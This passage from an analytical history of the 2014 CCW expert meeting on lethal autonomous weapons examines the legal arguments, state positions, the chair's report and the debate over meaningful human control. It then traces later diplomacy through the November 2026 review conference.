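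Docherty also addressed the argument that armies could confine the weapons to safe settings. She said it relies on armies always obeying the law, but some have little regard for it, and others might be tempted to break it in dire circumstances once they owned the weapons. This is a good reason to want a new rule, but it does not show that existing rules forbid the weapons, and the panel's claim was only about existing rules.

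Thomas Nash (2014) of Article 36 argued in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that human commanders have the legal duty to judge individual attacks, and he was wary of talk that implied weapons could make those judgements. Waxman would presumably answer that a commander can fulfil the duty by choosing a suitable weapon and a suitable place, so the two disagree about how much a single human judgement can cover.

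Docherty told the meeting that there were legal experts "with different points of view than those on the panel". Roff, speaking for ICRAC (2014), made much the same point, noting that all of Wednesday's legal experts had said the law of war could govern autonomous weapons. The complaint was fair because delegates heard three supporters of existing law before any opponent on the central legal question, although critics had places elsewhere on the programme and Heyns spoke in the second legal session. Pakistan's "unanimous view" therefore reflected the choice of speakers and is little evidence of opinion among international lawyers.

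### Israel's position

Israel joined the discussion on Thursday morning. According to Wareham, its delegation asked others to keep an "open mind" because it was difficult to foresee what weapons would look like in 10 to 30 years. The delegation said it was "unfounded" to argue that such weapons could "never" reach certain capabilities, and it wanted states to assess each system case by case.

The delegation also described how restrictions on use could compensate for the technology's limits. A human could restrict a weapon to a particular territory, task or kind of target, and designers could program it to wait for human input when the situation was unclear. Israel thought such weapons might comply with the law better than people because they would be more predictable and unemotional.

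Boulanin and Grip, however, write that Israel "did not express a position" at the May meeting. They instead quote its statement of 13 November 2014, which criticised "sweeping, non-nuanced, clear-cut statements" and again asked for case-by-case examination. The most likely explanation is that Israel spoke in May without submitting a text, because Boulanin and Grip cite written statements on the UN website, while Wareham worked from notes taken in the room. They may also have meant that Israel took no position on a ban or a moratorium. Wareham's summary is too detailed to dismiss, and it closely matches what Israel said six months later.

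### Whether weapons reviews are enough

Several supporters of existing law relied on weapons reviews to keep unlawful systems out of service. India doubted that these reviews would be enough, because states had agreed on the wording of the review requirement when humans were central to the use of force. Someone reviewing a rifle can largely leave it to the soldier to tell combatants from civilians, but someone reviewing an autonomous weapon would have to examine how well the weapon itself can do this.

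Australia asked whether two states could reach different conclusions about the same system, and Pakistan objected that reviews are unilateral. Human Rights Watch pointed out that many states do not conduct reviews and few, if any, do so openly. Nash added that reviewers would need a shared understanding of meaningful human control before they could check for it.

The Netherlands said its expert committee considered ethical, technical, social and political questions as well as legal ones. Waxman and Switzerland favoured more transparency. This would help other governments learn from a careful review, but it would not oblige a state to abandon a weapon its own lawyers had approved. Human Rights Watch supported reviews as a complement to a ban, since they could reveal when a project was approaching forbidden technology.

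### The Martens Clause

If the specific rules leave a gap, the Martens Clause might fill it. It first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899 (ICRC, 2017), and versions of it are in the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their 1977 Additional Protocols. Its appeal to humanity and public conscience gave critics a way to bring Asaro's moral argument into the law.

Melzer said that the clause was not a binding rule and that public conscience was a valid consideration only in ethics. Waxman denied that the clause imposed additional requirements, and said that the contrary reading did not reflect the view of many states. The United States said that it merely restated that customary principles apply where no specific law exists, and that those principles did not prohibit autonomy in weapons. The Americans also worried about tying law to public opinion, saying that people often denounce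 new weapons and that the law would have to change each time opinion did.

The Red Cross replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause effective in addressing rapid changes in military technology, and that the clause was part of customary international law. Heyns called autonomous weapons the "exact kind of situation" for which the clause exists. Brazil called it a "keystone" that "allows us to navigate safely in new and dangerous waters". India also considered it an important reference point, but doubted that it could filter out unlawful new weapons by itself.

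The Red Cross made the stronger argument about whether the clause has legal force, but that does not settle what the clause forbids. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons fail both of its tests, because robots cannot feel the compassion that restrains killing and because the prospect of machines deciding who dies "shocks the conscience of many". Canada's earlier observation that such reactions can fade applies to the second claim, and shock among "many" people does not establish what the public conscience is.

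Human Rights Watch's best evidence was the ban on blinding lasers, which it said states had adopted largely because of concerns under the Martens Clause. But those states still had to write a protocol, so the precedent suggests that the clause can persuade governments to make a new prohibition. It gives less support to the idea that the clause prohibits a weapon on its own.

### Who answers for an attack on civilians

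Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy troop carriers near a town, but its software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and the weapon kills the passengers. Nobody meant to harm them, so responsibility is harder to assign than if the commander had launched the weapon to kill civilians. Even Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* (2014), which expressed serious doubts about accountability, accepted that a human who intentionally misused such a weapon could presumably be held criminally responsible.

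Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen, who opened the second legal session, would assess responsibility at the moment of launch. He saw it as mainly a matter of command and control, and said that programmers, commanders and civilian supervisors would remain subject to the law. On this view, an investigator would ask what the commander knew when she launched the weapon. If test reports had shown that it confused buses with troop carriers, she would have a case to answer.

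ICRAC objected that Marauhn's approach treats the launch as the final human decision to attack, when the commander has handed that decision to the machine. She did not choose the bus as a target. Australia asked about a guided weapon that unexpectedly misses. In that case, too, the commander does not intend the result, but she has chosen the target that the weapon fails to hit. An autonomous weapon may function perfectly mechanically and still choose the wrong target.

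If the tests had revealed nothing, Marauhn's approach might leave the commander blameless. The programmer may have written the faulty code years earlier with no particular attack in mind. Participants at the ICRC's March meeting had already raised the problem that programmers and commanders may lack the knowledge or intent needed for a war crime. A soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may not be a war criminal either, so the gap is not entirely new. But a court can question the soldier about what he saw and why he fired. Human Rights Watch (2015) later concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability.

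Sweden held that the state is legally responsible however many people and machines share the decision. Victims' families could therefore hold a government to account even if no one identifies a guilty individual. But state responsibility does not punish anyone, so it does not address Human Rights Watch's concern about deterrence.

According to Boulanin and Grip, Germany said it was still contentious whether the machine, programmer, producer, commander, operator or state should be held responsible. Their footnote cites Marauhn's talk, so the list probably came from him as an invited expert, not from the German government. In her summary, Ambassador Stevens of Sierra Leone said the "accountability gap" needed remedies, although Marauhn had argued that those responsible would not escape accountability.

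### Human rights, policing and the decision to go to war

Heyns, speaking in a personal capacity, wanted the meeting to look beyond the law of war. He said that human rights law applies at all times and complements the law of war during a conflict. It protects the right to life and human dignity. In his 2013 report, he had argued that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have power over human life and death.

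The right to life limits killing more tightly outside armed conflict. A soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, but police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Police must therefore make a judgement about a particular person at a particular moment, which a weapon programmed to attack a category of people would not do. The objection based on dignity is separate, because it would still apply if a machine assessed the threat correctly.

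Mexico warned that autonomous weapons could be used outside armed conflict, and Ireland mentioned law enforcement. Amnesty International (2014) wanted a prohibition that covered policing and less-lethal robotic weapons. In its closing statement, ICRAC (2014) agreed that using machine decisions to coerce people offends human dignity even when no one dies. The United States maintained that the law of war was the relevant framework because it governs weapons reviews. That framework does not cover policing, which helps explain why Heyns thought it "equally important" to discuss the weapons in the Human Rights Council.

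In his second talk, Melzer discussed the law on starting wars. He accepted that autonomous weapons could lower the attacker's risk but said that other means of warfare do so too. He rejected the idea that autonomous weapons would escalate conflicts, because states must settle disputes peacefully and comply with the law of war. He also said that political leaders were unlikely to delegate the decision to use force and that nobody was designing the weapons to replace the highest levels of command.

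His critics worried about what those leaders would decide. India expected a few states to gain a military advantage and thought it "illogical" to assume they would not use it. Austria and Germany also feared that restraint would weaken, and Japan had raised the same concern in the ethics session. Melzer's appeal to legal duties does not answer these concerns, because states have fought wars since 1945 despite their duty to settle disputes peacefully. Armed drones had already kept attackers' crews out of danger for more than a decade and were the obvious source of evidence, but the meeting avoided that subject.

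## The chair's report and how states and NGOs received the meeting

On the afternoon of Friday 16 May, a few hours after the last national statements, Simon-Michel gave delegates a draft of his report. The only corrections Wareham mentions are that Simon-Michel restored the missing word "informal" to the title and added four countries to the list of participants. Nobody debated the text, which is normal for a chair's personal report. The final version is four pages long. SIPRI's yearbook lists it as document CCW/MSP/2014/3, dated 11 June 2014.

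The following Tuesday, France told the Conference on Disarmament that the report was objective and contained no recommendations, according to UN Geneva's *Conference Hears Reports from Bodies Dealing with Outer Space, Fissile Material* (2014). Governments had no need to contest such a report, so their silence is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

### What the chair wrote

Simon-Michel reported that most delegations now understood the weapons better, but that they thought it too early to say where the talks should lead or to agree on a definition. He listed four options that speakers had raised: exchanging information, developing best practices, imposing a moratorium on research and banning the weapons pre-emptively. He wrote of "many" or "some" delegations without naming them, so readers could not tell from the report that only five states had asked for a ban.

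The reference to a moratorium on research is odd, because no speaker in Wareham's notes asked for a halt to research in particular. Pakistan wanted a halt to development and use, Austria wanted a freeze on weapons programmes, and Arkin wanted to hold back deployment. The Czech Republic considered a halt to research hard to enforce. The wording also made a moratorium easier to dismiss, since South Korea and the United States were both worried about hindering civilian robotics.

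In the technical part, Simon-Michel described autonomy as the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention. His wording was close to that of Heyns and the Red Cross, and much broader than his own country's description, which also required unpredictable and adaptive behaviour. He recorded a suggestion that states measure autonomy by objective criteria, such as how well a machine perceives its surroundings.

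On ethics, Simon-Michel noted doubts that a machine could reason morally or resolve a dilemma. He also noted the reply that a commander or operator would still be deciding to use force. The legal part covered the Martens Clause, weapons reviews and the possible gap in accountability. It also mentioned due process and protection from inhumane treatment, two rights that had received little attention in the legal sessions. On military uses, he wrote that the weapons could transform warfare, although some speakers saw little interest in deploying them because armed forces need to keep control of their operations. The risks he listed included cyberattack, unpredictable behaviour and difficulty working with other systems.

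These details come from Wareham's summary, which relies on highlights that Reaching Critical Will selected. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the Campaign. This may be why the summary covers the military risks but none of the possible benefits, even though Simon-Michel had mentioned a possible reduction in collateral damage that morning.

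### How much agreement there was on human control

The Campaign attached most importance to a sentence about meaningful human control. Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) quoted Simon-Michel as writing that "many interventions stressed that the notion of meaningful human control could be useful" in dealing with autonomy. He added that others thought the concept needed further study.

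Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, called human control "the primary point of common ground" in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, an editorial for the programme's final bulletin from the meeting. Acheson also wrote there that the chair's report reflected an "emerging consensus". The same phrases appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* and in Wareham's account that September. The three texts therefore amount to one judgement, made by people who were working for a ban, though they drew different conclusions from it. Acheson thought human control could provide a basis for prohibiting weapons that do not allow it, while Wareham called it a firm basis for continued discussions.

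The concept of meaningful human control had considerable support. Germany stressed the importance of such control over decisions of life and death and was pleased that this view was "widely shared". Croatia considered human control "vital", and Argentina wanted the talks to focus on the concept because it was so hard to define weapons that did not exist. The United Kingdom said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons and had no plans to develop fully autonomous ones.

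But these governments did not all want the same thing. Austria believed that weapons without meaningful human control already violated international humanitarian law, and called on states to freeze their programmes. The United Kingdom asked only for another round of informal talks, so its endorsement required no change in British policy. The NGO Article 36, in its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), proposed a treaty that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks. Germany, despite its enthusiasm, had asked in the ethics session what "meaningful human control" meant, and later suggested that the concept might guide discussion without being a legal principle.

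The United States objected that the phrase "meaningful human control" did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon, a position consistent with the Pentagon's directive. Article 36 had proposed requiring human control over each attack, a standard that careful testing and a commander's decision to deploy may not meet. India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion.

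Pakistan also called meaningful human control "vague", but for a different reason. It feared states would adopt the concept in place of a ban, and said it would not accept this as an alternative to prohibiting machines from killing people. Wareham writes that "only India and the United States seemed hesitant" to endorse the idea, but her notes on Pakistan's closing statement contradict this. Canada also listed the meaning of human control among the open questions.

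On the last morning, Ambassador Biontino more accurately reported a "widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always be maintained", but no clear definition of what it should look like. Later in 2014, UNIDIR likewise found the idea "intuitively appealing" although nobody had defined it precisely. "Emerging consensus" fairly describes agreement on the general principle, but it exaggerates agreement on the phrase, and even more so on any rule that might follow from it. By November, Article 36 was itself asking states to explain what they meant by "meaningful", "adequate" or "sufficient" control.

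### What states wanted next

None of the governments that spoke on the final morning objected to further work on the subject, but their statements during the week show that they disagreed about its purpose and format.

| Next step | Countries that supported it |
|---|---|
| A pre-emptive ban | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Pakistan |
| A freeze on existing and new programmes | Austria |
| More informal talks in the CCW | Canada, India, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
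| More CCW talks, with no format specified | Argentina, Australia, Croatia, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Talks in the CCW and in other forums | Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand |
| No commitment before November | China, Russia |

Ecuador wanted a protocol against both the design and the use of the weapons. Egypt wanted the talks to end in a prohibition and proposed a moratorium in the meantime. Cuba joined the group on the last day, saying that states should outlaw the weapons before anyone used them. Pakistan made the most detailed proposal, asking for a new CCW protocol, an immediate moratorium on development and use, and formal negotiations instead of endless discussion. The five states calling for a ban were a small share of the 117 parties, and under the consensus rule any party could block one.

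Austria defended its proposed freeze by saying that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed". Spain had already said in the opening debate that it was premature to propose a moratorium before states had jointly defined its scope. This was a serious practical objection. Canada said it was not developing lethal autonomous weapons and Germany said it did not intend to have them, so both could have accepted a freeze without stopping any work. But without an agreed scope, a government with a more ambitious programme could have called its weapon merely automated and continued to develop it.

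Arkin, by contrast, supported a moratorium "until we can agree upon definitions", which makes the lack of a definition a reason to pause. That would work if governments were willing to pause whenever they were in doubt, but Spain's objection applies to any government that is not. France thought it too early to take a definitive position while the advantages and disadvantages were still unclear, although it said that humans should remain the only ones making decisions. Its argument for waiting is stronger against a ban than against a moratorium, since states can lift a moratorium when they know more.

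Supporters of a ban cited the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent. Ecuador called it an "excellent example", and the Holy See said it showed why states had to act before a technology spread. The Czech Republic asked whether delegates even knew what they wanted to regulate, limit or ban, and said that autonomous weapons were nothing like blinding lasers. The objection has force because a blinding laser is a particular device with a particular effect, whereas autonomy can be a feature of an aircraft, a missile or a gun. Still, the precedent shows that the CCW can deal with weapons that armies have not yet fielded. Simon-Michel used it for this limited purpose in his closing remarks.

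The choice of forum was less contentious. Every delegation welcomed work in the CCW, which Italy called the "most appropriate framework" and Russia valued for balancing humanitarian concerns with military ones. Brazil, however, insisted that the CCW's work must not prevent the Human Rights Council from acting within its own mandate. Austria, Mexico and New Zealand also wanted to keep other forums open. A second forum would let these governments pursue the issue elsewhere if one country blocked progress in the CCW, though they were not trying to replace it. India described the May meeting as a test case for whether the CCW could respond to new technology.

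### Reactions from campaigners, experts and the press

Just before the meeting, Jody Williams released a statement in which twenty Nobel Peace laureates endorsed the call for a ban. When the meeting ended, Human Rights Watch quoted Wareham as saying the call had become "a central feature of the debate". Speakers often returned to it, and Simon-Michel included a ban among his four options, but most governments that spoke neither supported a ban nor rejected it outright. The NGOs had more success in getting states to take them seriously. By Wareham's count, 14 of the 26 countries that spoke on the last morning acknowledged the role of civil society.

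The Campaign then asked the parties for more formal talks, in a Group of Governmental Experts. Switzerland wanted the talks to stay informal so that everyone could contribute, but suggested holding several sessions over a year, with subgroups for particular issues. It suggested that these talks might produce a more collective report or draft recommendations.

The invited experts still disagreed about the law. Heyns told the Arms Control Association a few days later that new legal concepts would be necessary, which Waxman had denied in Geneva. Heyns was also more cautious than the Campaign about human control. He reported "a lot of interest" in the concept and said it needed further development.

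Simon-Michel remarked on the "copious media coverage", which he found unusual for a disarmament meeting. Wareham lists coverage in 14 countries, and the American comedy programme *The Colbert Report* broadcast a segment on killer robots during the week. Much of the coverage came before the meeting began. Wareham's list includes eleven articles from 12 May, the day the Campaign briefed UN correspondents in Geneva. Two days earlier, *Foreign Affairs* had published "The Case Against Killer Robots" by Denise Garcia, a member of the Campaign's delegation.

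Some headlines overstated what the meeting could do. *The Verge* announced that "puny humans" were meeting "to decide fate of killer robots". The *Daily Caller* was more accurate, expecting only a debate on a ban. The United States had asked delegates to focus on how the technology was likely to develop instead of on images from popular culture. The killer-robot label made this harder, but it also helped bring public attention to a treaty little known outside the field.

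### The decision of November 2014

The CCW parties discussed the subject again at their annual meeting in November, where Simon-Michel presented his report. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes "stark divisions" among the states. Much of the argument was about procedure. Human Rights Watch (2014) complained that delegates were debating whether to meet for four or five days in 2015, and whether to have documentation, while the technology was advancing rapidly.

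The United States wanted at least five days of informal talks. Its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014) favoured work on best practices for weapons reviews and said it was still premature to choose an outcome. Human Rights Watch replied that "the best practice is no acquisition and no use".

On 14 November the parties agreed by consensus to hold another informal meeting of "up to five days" in the week of 13 to 17 April 2015. Russia could have blocked the decision. In May it had seen "a lot more questions than answers" and had said that states should not hurry and that any further work should keep the existing format. The decision largely met these conditions.

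The new mandate, which Reaching Critical Will reproduces, repeated most of the 2013 language, but the chair was now to report under "his or her own responsibility". It included neither the Group of Governmental Experts that the Campaign wanted nor the negotiations that Pakistan wanted. The outcome was almost exactly what India had said in May it would not object to, the same mandate for another year.

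Biontino chaired a third informal meeting in April 2016, according to UNODA. The parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. Consensus remained difficult. SIPRI reports that Russia insisted on cutting the group's time for 2019 from ten days to seven. In 2021 the experts could not agree on a report for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The UN General Assembly meanwhile became a second forum, and its resolution 78/241 led to the Secretary-General's report, United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). By the middle of the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according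 to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), so on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. The parties, now 128, gave themselves two years to do this, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The Campaign, now known as Stop Killer Robots, called the mandate "watered-down".
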